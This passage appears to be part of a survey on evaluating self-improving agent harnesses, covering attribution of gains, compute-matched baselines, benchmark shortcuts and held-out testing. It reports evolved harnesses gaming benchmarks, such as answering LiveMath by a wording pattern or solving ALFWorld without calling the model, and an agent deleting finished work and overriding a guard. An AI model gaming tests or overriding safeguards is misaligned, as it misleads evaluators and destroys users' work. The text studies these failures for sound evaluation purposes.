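Lin, Liu and colleagues measured the precision and recall of these predictions over nine rounds on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2. Precision is the share of predicted changes that happened, and recall is the share of actual changes that the agent predicted.

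| Prediction | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task will be fixed | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Task will regress | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted about half of the fixes that occurred, but two-thirds of the fixes it predicted did not happen. It was much worse at predicting regressions. Only 5 of the 43 it predicted occurred, and it missed 40 others. Random guesses would have been right two or three times on average, and at least five times in about 9% of cases, so these results are weak evidence that the agent could predict regressions at all. Lin, Liu and colleagues conclude that it can justify why an edit should help but cannot reliably predict what the edit will break. One plausible reason is that the agent can see what went wrong in a failed attempt, but not how close a successful one came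 to failing.

The baselines also show how much the results fluctuated. The precision of a random guess equals the share of tasks that changed, so a baseline of 6.5% over nine rounds of 89 tasks implies about 52 fixes. Subtracting the 45 regressions leaves a net gain of about 7 tasks, close to the 6.5 tasks by which the best harness beat the original. Regressions, whether caused by the edits or by noise, offset most of the fixes.

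### What a correct prediction shows

Random guessing across all 89 tasks is too easy a baseline for the predicted fixes, because the editing agent knows which tasks failed and only those can be fixed. A harness that solves 70% to 77% of the tasks leaves roughly 20 to 27 unsolved. With about 5.8 fixes per round, random picks from the unsolved tasks would be right about a quarter of the time. The agent was right 33.7% of the time, which is about five times the rate for guessing across all 89 tasks but only moderately better than guessing among the unsolved ones.

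Unstable tasks make correct predictions even easier. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt. It will fail both attempts in a quarter of rounds, and after such a round it has a 75% chance of solving the task at least once in the next two attempts, even if nobody edits the harness. If one success counts as a fix, a prediction that an edit will fix this task will usually come true even if the edit has no effect.

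A better baseline comes from running the old harness again and counting how many of the predicted fixes appear anyway. If 12 of 30 predicted fixes appear with the new harness and 9 appear with the old one, the edits account for about 3. This requires another evaluation in each round, but it also shows how many of the regressions are noise.

Making several edits in the same round also makes it hard to tell which one helped. The manifest for the fifth round, for instance, listed the same four tasks as predicted fixes for both the rule against deleting finished work and the guard that enforces it. If those tasks improve, both predictions come true, even if one edit did nothing. The edit to the time limit has a similar problem because it had three parts. It let the agent set the limit, added advice on running long jobs in the background, and added a hint that appears after a timeout. Even if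 eight tasks were fixed, that would not show which part had helped.

More specific predictions can narrow down the mechanism. In the seventh round, the agent failed both attempts at a task that required setting up a web server. In the attempt that Lin, Liu and colleagues describe, the agent got the site working, then deleted the page and reset the repository, supposedly to leave things clean for grading. The guard detected this but let the agent override it. The next edit removed the override for deletions of this kind. In the following round, the agent set up the site and tried the same cleanup in both attempts. The guard blocked the cleanup, the agent left the site alone, and both attempts passed.

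This is much stronger evidence than a changed result, because each step of the supposed mechanism appears in the execution record. The agent still tried to delete the page, so the improvement did not come from the agent learning to leave the page alone. Running the new harness with only the guard's refusal switched off would complete the test.

The evidence is weaker for a statistics task that the sixth round fixed. The agent was supposed to estimate two quantities with a particular sampling program. In the failed attempt, it calculated them by another method, submitted those values and stopped the program before it finished. The system then added reminders against substitute checks and extended the guard to protect scripts. In the successful attempt, the agent tried a short run of the required program and then ran it in full. The agent had to override the guard, so the guard was active,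 but the published account doesn't show a reminder stopping the agent as it began to repeat its mistake. The agent passed the task on both attempts in that round and in the next four, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the record doesn't show which edit was responsible.

Experimenters can test explanations more directly if they plant a fault themselves, because they can then compare the system's diagnosis with a known cause.

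### Records without explanations

Another approach is to record what changed and leave out the explanation. The component-aware feedback of Lin, Nian and Fang treats each function and each top-level constant in a program as a component. After every evaluation, software compares the child with its parent and stores two things:

C = {n : p[n] ≠ p′[n]}

Δ = μ(p′) − μ(p)

Here p[n] is the code of component n in the parent and p′[n] is its code in the child, so C is the set of components that the modification added, removed or changed. μ is the list of everything the evaluator measures, and Δ is the change in each measure. The model that writes the next edit receives the ten most recent entries. Producing an entry takes little compute, because it needs neither extra evaluations nor a language model's account of what the edit did. Lin, Nian and Fang consider such accounts expensive and hard to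 trust.

They tested the method on BRIGHT, a benchmark of twelve datasets for searches that require reasoning. Each program finds documents by keyword and uses a language model to rank them. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the top ten results are ordered. They compared the method with AdaEvolve, the same search system without the new records. With a budget of 100 steps and three runs per dataset, the records raised the average held-out score from 0.323 to 0.346. The spread between runs implies a standard error of about 0.010, so the gain is probably real. On ten of the datasets, the search with records reached AdaEvolve's final search score in a median of 31 steps.

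The method did worse than AdaEvolve on three datasets. On one of them, the competition mathematics dataset AoPS, it scored 0.087, which was also below the starting program's 0.130. Its average score was better, but its evolved programs used a third more tokens per query than AdaEvolve's. The records included token use, but the search objective did not reward reducing it. When the objective also rewarded saving tokens, the method scored 0.305 with 11% fewer tokens, while AdaEvolve scored 0.296. On circle packing, a geometry problem with a single score, the records made almost no difference.

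It is less clear that the gain came from linking changes in the measures to particular components. On three datasets, AdaEvolve averaged 0.358. Showing the model more measures raised this to 0.382, and adding the list of changed components raised it to 0.403. Lin, Nian and Fang credit each addition with about half of the gain. But the 0.021 gain from adding the list has a standard error of about 0.017, and on the biology dataset the search did better without the list.

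Better edits would not prove that the records identify causes in any case. Each entry links a whole set of changes to one set of results, as these two consecutive entries from a biology run show:

| | Entry 10 | Entry 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Constants changed | Window from 25 to 15, stride of 5 added | Window from 15 to 20, stride removed, depth from 100 to 50 |
| Functions changed | Main function, reordering, reading the model's answer | Main function |
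| Score | 0.294 → 0.383 | 0.383 → 0.285 |
| Best score possible with the documents found | 0.481 → 0.481 | 0.481 → 0.400 |
| Share of that best score achieved | 61% → 80% | 80% → 71% |
| Model calls per query | 1 → 18 | 18 → 1 |

In entry 10, the gain must have come from ordering the documents better, because the documents found were no better than before. The parent asked the model to order documents only once, while the child moved a window of 15 documents through the 100 candidates in steps of 5, which takes 18 calls. Most of the gain probably came from this change, but the entry also includes rewritten instructions for the model and new code for reading its answers. Either of these could also have raised the score, or even lowered it slightly.

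The fall in Entry 11's score can be divided further, between finding documents and ordering them, because the score is the best possible score multiplied by the share achieved. Averaging over the two orders in which these factors can be changed, as a Shapley value does, attributes about 0.062 of the loss to finding documents and 0.037 to ordering them. Halving the number of documents retrieved is the most likely cause of the first part. The second part has more possible causes, because the modification removed the stride, enlarged the window and left fewer documents to order. The detailed measures therefore show which stage of the program got worse, but not which edit was responsible.

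A model might infer from these entries that adding a stride improves the result by 0.089 and removing it worsens the result by 0.099. Testing that would require a program that differs from the child in entry 10 only in its stride. The entries are more useful for choosing which tests of this kind to run, since they show where results changed and which components changed at the same time.

### Whether the new code ran

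An edit that works only through a particular piece of code cannot have helped with a task if that code never ran. Checking whether the code ran takes little effort and can rule out an explanation without further experiments.

*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into a system for evolving harnesses. Each new harness must define an event that shows its change in action, and the software records it each time it occurs. If the event never occurs on a sample of tasks, the system treats the change as inert and rejects the harness. Harnesses that pass must then beat their parent by a statistically significant margin.

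The check is easy to pass, since one occurrence in the whole sample is enough. It also covers everything added since the original harness, not just since the parent, so an edit that never runs could pass because an inherited edit ran. *Raven* (2026), a later report on a system that builds on HarnessBank, acknowledges that the check does not establish the newest edit's causal contribution.

Recording which tasks the code ran on is more informative than recording only whether it ran, but the results on those tasks should be compared with the parent's results on the same tasks. The message to stuck agents that Zhang and colleagues' system switched on appears only after 50 tool messages. If the agent solves 10% of the tasks on which the message appears and 70% of the others, the message may still be helpful, because it appears mainly on hard tasks. The experimenter can add a silent version of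 the trigger to the parent, which records when the message would have appeared but doesn't send it. The two programs behave alike until the trigger fires, so any systematic difference in success afterwards is due to the message.

Leaving out the tasks on which an edit never runs also removes noise. Suppose an edit runs on 20% of tasks and raises success on them by 25 points, so the overall gain is 5 points. If the outcome differs between parent and child on 22.4% of all tasks, the formula for paired tests shows that detecting the overall gain takes about 700 tasks. If the outcome differs on 40% of the tasks on which the edit runs, detecting the 25-point gain takes about 50 such tasks, and finding those takes about 250 tasks in total. This method works only for edits that have no effect until their trigger occurs. A new line in the system prompt can influence the agent from its first step,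 so there are no unaffected tasks to leave out.

### Extra machinery and equal scores

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes two agents with equal scores and very different amounts of code. The paper's system, SIFT, repeatedly modifies a coding agent. One version, node 9, added a tool for running a project's tests and one instruction to use it. Its child, node 24, kept both changes and added a much larger tool that analyses the test files before the agent starts work. Both solved 44% of a 50-task subset of Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages.

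The equal scores don't prove that the analyser did nothing, because it could have repaired three tasks and broken three others. Only a task-by-task comparison would show this. On all 225 tasks, node 9 solved 35.6% and node 24 solved 33.8%, a difference of four tasks. If 11.5% of tasks flip by chance, as in *WatchPoint*, the standard error is about five tasks, so the four-task drop doesn't show whether the analyser did harm.

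The published code searches for test files only in C++ and Python projects, so in the other four languages the analyser receives an empty list. If the tool fails, the program logs the error and carries on. A next step could be to check an execution record for how often the analyser found any tests, how often its suggested code was usable, and whether the agent did better on those tasks. If the analyser rarely produced anything useful, the equal scores would be easy to explain.

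Reading the code is sometimes enough to show that an edit cannot run. To reduce testing, SIFT has a language model compare pairs of agents by their code, without test results. On TerminalBench, one modified agent solved 19 of 50 tasks during the search, and its main addition was a step for verifying its own work. The model wrote that this step "likely does nothing on default runs" because it was behind a setting that is off by default. In three full evaluations, that agent averaged 25.0 of 89 tasks, while the starting agent averaged 26.0. The agent the model chose had solved 18 tasks in the search but averaged 32.7 in the full evaluations.

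The model ranked the agents more accurately when it saw more of the code. Across 50 agents from a Polyglot search, its ranking correlated at 0.68 with their actual ranking when it read the full files that differed, but at only 0.40 when it read lists of changes. A list of changes can show that a verification step was added but not that the step is never enabled. These rankings predict which agents will do well overall, so they help in deciding what to test, but they don't measure the effect of any particular edit.

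### Causal profiling

When an edit is meant to make a program faster, its author usually claims to have sped up a part that was slowing the program down. An ordinary profiler, which measures how much time a program spends in each part, is a poor test of that claim. Suppose a program runs two functions at the same time, one taking 10 seconds and the other 9, and finishes when both are done. The profiler attributes about half of the work to each. But speeding up the slower function alone can save at most 1 second, and speeding up the faster one alone saves nothing.

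*Coz* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2015) introduced causal profiling, which estimates how much speeding up a line of code would shorten a program's running time, before anyone has found a way to speed it up. Whenever that line runs, the profiler briefly pauses everything else that is running, which makes the line faster relative to the rest of the program. Subtracting the inserted pauses from the total running time gives the time the program would have taken if the line had really been faster.

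In the example, making the slower function 20% faster would cut its time from 10 seconds to 8. To simulate this, the profiler pauses the other function for 0.2 seconds during each second that the slower one runs. The slower function still finishes after 10 seconds, but the other is paused for a total of 2 seconds and now finishes after 11. Subtracting those 2 seconds gives 9, the time the program would take with the real improvement. Doing the same for the faster function delays the slower one by 1.8 seconds, to 11.8. Subtracting the pauses gives 10 seconds, so speeding up the faster function would not make the program finish sooner.

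Curtsinger and Berger used the results to choose what to optimise, and sped up the database SQLite by 25% and the caching system Memcached by 9%. The same method can test the reason given for an edit already made. Suppose an AI system's explanation for a 15% speed-up is that one function now takes half as long. The experimenter can profile the parent and simulate halving that function's running time. A predicted gain of about 15% would support the explanation, while a gain of 2% would suggest that most of the speed-up came from elsewhere, such as another edit or a change in memory layout.

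Causal profiling measures only speed, and it assumes that the program does the same work when one part becomes faster. An agent with a time limit may violate that assumption, because faster tools leave it time for more attempts. The pauses could also make the agent run out of time. Causal profiling has no equivalent for accuracy, since pausing the rest of an agent cannot simulate a better prompt or a more useful memory. To test those, an experimenter has to make the change and run the agent again.

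## Separating better code from extra computation and benchmark shortcuts

An experimenter can know which edit raised a score, and how, without knowing whether the program got better at its job. Some edits raise the score by making the agent try each task several times, which the original program could have done too. Others add a benchmark shortcut, a rule that exploits the test's design. The edit causes the gain in both cases, but the gain may be worth little to anyone who wants to use the program.

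### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time. If it makes five independent attempts and a reliable test picks out any success, it will solve the task 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), even though the agent itself hasn't improved. Without such a test, the benefit depends on how the agent chooses among its answers. Choosing the most common answer works well if the wrong answers all differ. But if every failed attempt gives the same wrong answer, this method is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

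A compute-matched baseline is the original program given as much computation per task as the modified one uses. As the example shows, there can be several such baselines, because the experimenter has to decide how the original should use its extra attempts. The experimenter also has to decide how to measure computation. Adding twenty pages of notes to the prompt may greatly increase the number of tokens without changing the number of model calls.

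Most studies of self-improving systems don't compare the system with a baseline given the same budget. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. It found that 87% compared the system with some baseline, but only 37% matched the baseline's budget. Four of 20 established works matched it. An AI assistant did much of the classification, but the share with matched budgets was similar, at 34%, in a random sample that people checked.

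Keeping the model's weights fixed rules out training as the cause of a gain, but it doesn't rule out extra computation, because a new harness can call the same model twice as often. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evolves harnesses by selection, and argues that all its gains must come from the harness because the weights never change. That argument doesn't separate the effect of better harness code from the effect of more model calls.

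Even under equal limits on computation, one program may use more than another. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents rewrite the code that trains AI models, and each rewrite is compared with the project's original code using the same hardware, evaluator and twelve-hour budget. This is stricter than comparing it with a published score from another machine. But if the original code stopped after two hours, an edit that only made it train for the full twelve could still score higher. The experimenter should therefore record how much computation each program used as well as how much it was allowed.

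### Harness-Delta Attribution

Harness-Delta Attribution, the method of Ding and colleagues, divides a gain among extra computation, shortcuts and everything else. It compares four programs:

- H0, the original harness
- H0-scale, the original harness with as much computation per task as the evolved one
- H1, the evolved harness
- H1-neutral, the evolved harness with every detected shortcut disabled

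With S for the score on the search set, the three parts of the gain are:

T = S(H0-scale) − S(H0)

O = S(H1) − S(H1-neutral)

G = S(H1-neutral) − S(H0-scale)

T is the gain from extra computation (test-time scaling), O is the gain from shortcuts (overfitting), and G is the remainder, which may include improvements that generalise. The three add up to the whole gain, S(H1) − S(H0), because S(H0-scale) and S(H1-neutral) cancel out.

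If the gain is statistically significant, an AI agent proposes a way to match H0's computation to H1's. It then searches the harness's code, prompts and execution records for shortcuts and disables each one with the smallest change it can. A person reviews the proposed match and the changes that disable shortcuts. If H1 uses no more computation than H0, H0-scale is the same as H0 and T is zero.

Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness system evolved a harness for the small model Qwen3-4B on 48 SWE-bench tasks. With the new harness, the agent received a notice when a command had failed to change any file, and an instruction to trim any patch that added at least 12 lines, deleted at least 8 or repeated itself too often. Ding and colleagues classed the trimming rule as a shortcut because its limits came from the search set, where successful fixes tended to be small.

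The evolved harness made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original. To match it, they gave the original three attempts per task instead of two, and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed. Converted from percentages to tasks, the results are:

| Program | Tasks solved beyond the original's total |
|---|---|
| H0 | 0 |
| H0-scale | 3 |
| H1-neutral | 10 |
| H1 | 13 |

T is therefore 3 tasks (23% of the gain), O is 13 − 10 = 3 tasks (23%), and G is 10 − 3 = 7 tasks (54%).

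These parts are less certain than the total. Even if disabling the size rule broke three tasks and repaired none, three flips would all go in the same direction by chance 25% of the time. For T, a third attempt can only help when any success counts, but a user without the benchmark's tests would have to choose among three patches and might choose badly. The extra attempt is therefore worth at most three tasks to that user.

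### Results on four benchmarks

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution system, covering 11 models. The systems were Meta-Harness, Agentic Harness Engineering and SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions. In the 21 combinations with a significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Together they accounted for more than half the gain in 14 cases.

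The benchmarks differed so much that the overall averages describe none of them well. Averaging the published results separately for each benchmark gives:

| Benchmark | Cases with a significant gain | Shortcuts (O) | Computation (T) | Remainder (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath, multiple-choice mathematics | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE, a creativity test | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
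| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 cases. If all four benchmarks had equal weight, shortcuts would account for 44% of the gain instead of 54%, and extra computation would account for 22%. The shortcut share therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks the experiment included, and it can't be used to estimate the share on other tests.

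Extra computation helps on CREATE because the task is to produce a varied set of good answers, and a larger set can earn more points. The harness that Meta-Harness evolved for Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 model calls per question. Giving the original harness equal computation produced 49% of the evolved harness's gain. SkillOpt, which could change only the instructions and not the number of calls, produced no significant gain on CREATE with either model tested.

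### A program that never calls the model and an answer that is always right

The most extreme case is the 503-line harness mentioned earlier, which Meta-Harness evolved for ALFWorld. It contains a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object, patterns for reading the task descriptions, and fixed procedures, such as putting an object in the fridge to cool it. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters solved none of the 50 search games with the original harness, while the new harness solved all 50 without calling the model.

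Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the program is for. It plays ALFWorld quickly, cheaply and almost perfectly. But it provides no evidence that the harness helps a model to act, and its rules may fail if someone rewords the tasks or adds an unfamiliar object. Ding and colleagues suspect that some of the rules came from what Claude Opus 4.8, which proposed the edits, already knew about this well-known benchmark.

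On LiveMath, the shortcut was to choose one type of answer option. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven. That option was right all 21 times, so a program could score 60% by choosing it whenever it appeared, without doing any mathematics.

All three evolution systems found this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that looked for the wording and returned that option without calling the model. SkillOpt made the option the default answer in its instructions, and Agentic Harness Engineering added a rule about it to the system prompt. Using a stronger model did not prevent this. When Claude Opus 4.8 both proposed the edits and answered the questions, the score rose by 17 out of 35 questions, and the attribution assigned the entire gain to the shortcut.

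### Why a held-out set can miss both

Testing on held-out tasks reveals rules that fit only the search tasks, but tasks from the same benchmark usually share its quirks. The ALFWorld program solved 93.3% of 120 held-out games, which included three task types and a room that were not in the search set. That is excellent generalisation by the usual standard, but the objects and the simulator's rules were the same, so the program's tables and recipes still worked.

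The special option also appeared in 53 of LiveMath's 124 held-out questions and was correct every time. The harness evolved for the 0.8-billion-parameter model answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71, or 31%. Scoring the two groups separately reveals this difference, which the overall score of 60% hides.

Extra computation also carries over to new tasks, since an agent that makes 20 calls per question during the search will make 20 in the final test. Testing on a held-out set can show that the program still scores higher, but it can't show whether the original would do as well with the same amount of computation.

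An experimenter can expose a shortcut by changing the test, without having to remove the shortcut from code that may depend on it. For example, they could reword LiveMath's special option, or write questions in which it is false. A program that has learned mathematics should do about as well as before, while one that matches the wording or always picks that option should do much worse.

### How far to trust the percentages

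Separating shortcuts from real improvements requires judgment. Ding and colleagues count a rule as a shortcut if it exploits a pattern specific to the benchmark instead of helping with the intended task more generally. Code that returns a fixed answer clearly qualifies. The warning about large patches is harder to classify, because many programmers would advise keeping a bug fix small. If a reviewer had accepted that rule as good practice, the shortcut share in the worked example would have been 0% and the remainder 77%.

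Any shortcut that the agent and the reviewer miss counts towards G. In two SWE-bench cases, the method found neither shortcuts nor extra computation and assigned the whole gain to G, yet both evolved harnesses did worse than the originals on held-out tasks. Missed shortcuts or luck could explain this. One of the gains was only four tasks out of 48. Even if all the flips were repairs, four in the same direction happen by chance 12.5% of the time, so the gain would not have been significant under McNemar's exact test and the analysis would have stopped there. The method resamples the tasks instead, which can be too lenient when there are so few flips.

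Disabling a shortcut can also damage code that relied on it. Suppose a modification raises a score from 40 to 60, and one of its edits adds a table of likely answers. Another new part of the program reads that table and crashes on many tasks when it is missing, so H1-neutral scores only 35. O is then 25 points, more than the total gain of 20. Adding the table alone to the original program would help show how much of O comes from this damage. If that raised the score only from 40 to 45, most of the 25 points would probably come from the crashes rather than the value of the shortcut.

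The published percentages would not reveal this problem, because the method caps them. It keeps O's share between 0% and 100%, limits T's share to whatever remains, and assigns the rest to G. In the example, O would appear as 100%. On CREATE, the original harness for one Qwen model beat the evolved one when given equal computation, so G was negative. The published figures are 100% for computation and 0% for the remainder, as if the evolved harness had matched the baseline. The uncapped scores are more informative because they show that it did worse.

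The results also depend on the order of comparison. T is the step from H0 to H0-scale, G the step from H0-scale to H1-neutral, and O the step from H1-neutral to H1, so the method in effect adds computation first and shortcuts last. Suppose the original solves 40 tasks, extra attempts alone raise this to 50, a shortcut alone also raises it to 50, and both together raise it to 52. In the method's order, computation accounts for 10 of the added tasks and the shortcut for 2. Adding the shortcut first would reverse those figures, as with the edits A, B and C earlier.

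Ding and colleagues describe G as an upper limit on generalisable improvement. That is true only if H0-scale gets no more help than it should and H1-neutral still works properly. In one CREATE case, the evolved harness made 2.46 calls per question and the original made 1.04, a ratio of about 2.4, but the matched baseline used three. G will be too small if the baseline gets too much help or H1-neutral is damaged, and too large if shortcuts are missed.

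### Matching the cost of the search

Harness-Delta Attribution compares the running costs of two finished programs but ignores the cost of finding the better one. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* asks whether the computation used in the search would have solved more tasks if the agent had spent it on the tasks directly. The experiment used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and gave each of four methods five attempts per task:

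- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the original harness.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the original harness, but each new attempt starts with a summary of the last.
- Harness evolution runs every task once per round and edits one shared harness between rounds, using a version of Agentic Harness Engineering.
- Harness scaling edits a separate harness for each task after each attempt.

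In one experiment, the methods had no access to test results and had to settle on one final answer. In the other, they could use test results, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The figures are average percentages of tasks solved with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

| Method | Without test results | With test results, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
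| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Harness evolution came last among the four methods in both experiments. With test results, it scored 79.0%, more than 11 points above the original, mostly because that score counts five attempts. On a single attempt, the evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks, only 2.1 points more than the original.

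Small differences in these results mean little, since the unmodified agent with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in the other, each averaged over two runs. Without test results, harness evolution scored 4.9 points below parallel sampling. This gap is more convincing, at roughly two to three standard errors if run-to-run noise is similar to that in the studies discussed earlier. Harness scaling did about as well as the simple methods. With ten attempts per task and test results, it solved 94.4% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, while sequential refinement solved 93.1%, parallel sampling 88.7% and harness evolution 86.5%.

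Harness evolution needs to run its search only once, so over many tasks it can use fewer attempts than parallel sampling. Five rounds on 89 tasks take 445 attempts, after which the new harness needs only one attempt per task. On 1,000 new tasks, that makes 1,445 attempts in total, compared with 5,000 for parallel sampling. The smaller total is an advantage if the harness helps with new tasks, but the average gain was zero when the experiment used separate tasks for the search and the final test.

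### Where changing the harness did help

The same study found the opposite on long games, where harness scaling clearly beat sequential refinement. The games were the 25 public ones in ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on efficiency as well as success, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person to complete a level gets a quarter of the credit.

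Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, instructions and tools during the game. Its score rose on 19 games and fell on 4, which would be very unlikely if the changes had no effect. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2.

One game suggests how the new tools helped. GPT-5.6 Terra had to compare small symbols but misjudged their size by eye. When it could keep notes but not write tools, it tried one combination after another and completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it completed all six levels in 256 actions.

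However, the budgets were less equal than they seem, because the limit of 2,000 actions per game for both versions didn't cover the computation used to write and run tools. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and ran them about 132 times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* leaves out the computation used to edit the harness on Terminal-Bench because including it would only strengthen the case against harness evolution. But changing the harness won on the games, so including that computation there would weaken the result.

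Both methods had the same twelve-hour limit on a second set of games, from EdgeBench. Harness scaling raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These gains are much smaller than those on ARC-AGI-3 and come from only five games with two runs each, but the shared time limit makes the comparison fairer.

The study suggests that a better harness can improve results more on games than on Terminal-Bench. A shell and a short prompt are already enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that these models can solve, while models playing an unfamiliar game benefit from tools made for it and get frequent feedback. A better harness may also help less on games when the model is stronger. The study notes that VISTA, the system it adapted for ARC-AGI-3, reportedly achieved perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5.0.

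### When the problem matters more than the search

A gain can also come from how people set up the problem. Besides the scaffold experiments described earlier, Gideoni and colleagues compared search methods on nine mathematical problems previously attempted by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's code-evolving system. The goal in each problem is to find a program that produces a better bound, such as a denser packing of circles in a square.

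They gave each method the same prompts and $20 of model use per problem, and used only Gemini 2.5 models. One simple method was the independent baseline from the scaffold experiments. The other wrote programs in batches and showed the model three randomly chosen programs from the previous batch. The independent method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. These results make it hard to credit ShinkaEvolve's performance to its more complex design, but it ran only once per problem, so the counts don't establish which method is best.

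On one problem, the uncertainty inequality, changing the formulation mattered far more than the choice of method. The inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. It limits how close to zero both can stop taking negative values. The task is to find a function that gives the lowest possible bound. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 by combining four polynomials. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the experiment kept that formulation and reached 0.3521.

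Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials instead of four and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as searching within the old formulation had. Someone who compared only the first and last bounds might credit the search with an improvement that came mostly from people changing the formulation.

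The evidence from other problems is weaker. When Gideoni and colleagues limited circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods found packings whose radii added up to 2.514, compared with about 2.63 without the limit. The limit ruled out the best solutions, so it was bound to lower the total, and the drop doesn't show that a wider search space would help with other problems. Also, not every search had reached the best result its formulation allowed. On a problem about how many spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions, the three methods found between 402 and 438, while AlphaEvolve, which probably had a larger budget, found 593.

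Gains from hints in the prompt can also be mistaken for the effect of a better search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known result and advice on where to place large and small circles. With that prompt, it found its best packing in all three runs, but with a plain prompt it did so in one of three. Three runs are too few to measure the difference precisely. The two simple methods did slightly worse with the expert prompt than with the plain one, perhaps because its advice addressed mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. A fair comparison therefore requires giving every method the same prompt, but that prompt can still favour the method it was written for.

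## Testing whether the effect holds for other tasks and models

Even an edit that improves a program without extra computation or shortcuts may help only with the tasks, model and time limit used in the experiment. Anyone who wants to use it elsewhere has to measure its effect again there.

### The adaptation gap

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, define the adaptation gap as the gain on development tasks, whose results guide the edits, minus the gain on held-out tasks:

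gap = [S_dev(revised) − S_dev(original)] − [S_held(revised) − S_held(original)]

Subtracting the original program's score on each set accounts for one set being harder than the other. Suppose a revision raises the development score from 50 to 62 and the held-out score from 30 to 38. The final scores differ by 24 points, but the gap between the gains is only 12 − 8 = 4 points. The gap doesn't show whether a revision improves the program, because a revision that gains nothing on either set has a gap of zero.

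A positive gap can come from edits that suit only the development tasks, or from selection bias if the system keeps the version with the highest development score. Rerunning that version on the development tasks removes the selection bias.

### Harnesses that models build and revise

Lehmann and Vahdati measured the gap on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, scored from 0 to 100. They used seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran each of these nine set-ups three times, which gave 27 lineages. In each lineage, a model wrote a complete game-playing harness from a nearly empty repository. The model then revised the harness twice, each time after it had played five development games, using the code, scores, costs and records of play. No person edited the code or gave advice between stages. All 81 versions also played the other 20 games, whose results the models never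 saw.

| Games | Average score of original harness | Change after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 development games | 26.13 | +8.42 |
| 20 held-out games | 24.54 | +2.80 |

The 95% interval for the average held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35 points, so the revisions may have had a useful average benefit or none. With 27 lineages, the experiment could reliably detect only an average gain of about 6.5 points or more. Reliably detecting a 3-point gain would take about 126 lineages and cost an estimated $85,000.

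The gap is 5.62 points, with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77. Selection bias can't explain it, because Lehmann and Vahdati used the second revision in every lineage, whatever its score, but the choice of games might. Their interval allows for variation between lineages but treats the 25 games as fixed, although the average change ranged from −15.03 on one game to +20.44 on another. With that much variation, randomly dividing the games into groups of 5 and 20 would give a gap with a standard error of about 3.7 points even if no revision favoured the development games. The observed gap is only 1.5 times as large, and leaving out one development game reduces it to 3.02. The evidence that the models fitted their harnesses to the five development games is suggestive, but not strong.

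On the held-out games, nine lineages gained more than 5 points, three lost more than 5, and 15 changed by less. To measure the noise, Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished harness ten times on those games and found a standard deviation of 3.99 points. If other harnesses are as noisy, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so a lineage's change has to exceed about 11 points to be distinguishable from noise.

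Some changes were that large. Lehmann and Vahdati chose three lineages and reran the first and last versions of each three times. A gain of 33.18 points was 30.82 in the reruns, and a loss of 15.18 was 16.57. The third change stayed close to zero. The large gain and the large loss came from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same reasoning effort, so one successful run is weak evidence of what the next will produce.

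### Choosing among saved versions

The models could have left a harness unchanged, but each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines. Lehmann and Vahdati later calculated what would have happened if every lineage had used its version with the highest development score. Nine lineages would have kept the original harness, six the first revision and twelve the second. The average held-out gain would have been 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68) instead of 2.80. Five lineages would have scored below their original harness, instead of twelve.

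Selection bias doesn't inflate the 4.53-point gain, because versions are chosen by their development scores and the gain is measured on separate, held-out games. Choosing each lineage's best version by its held-out score would show a gain of 6.13 points, which includes that bias.

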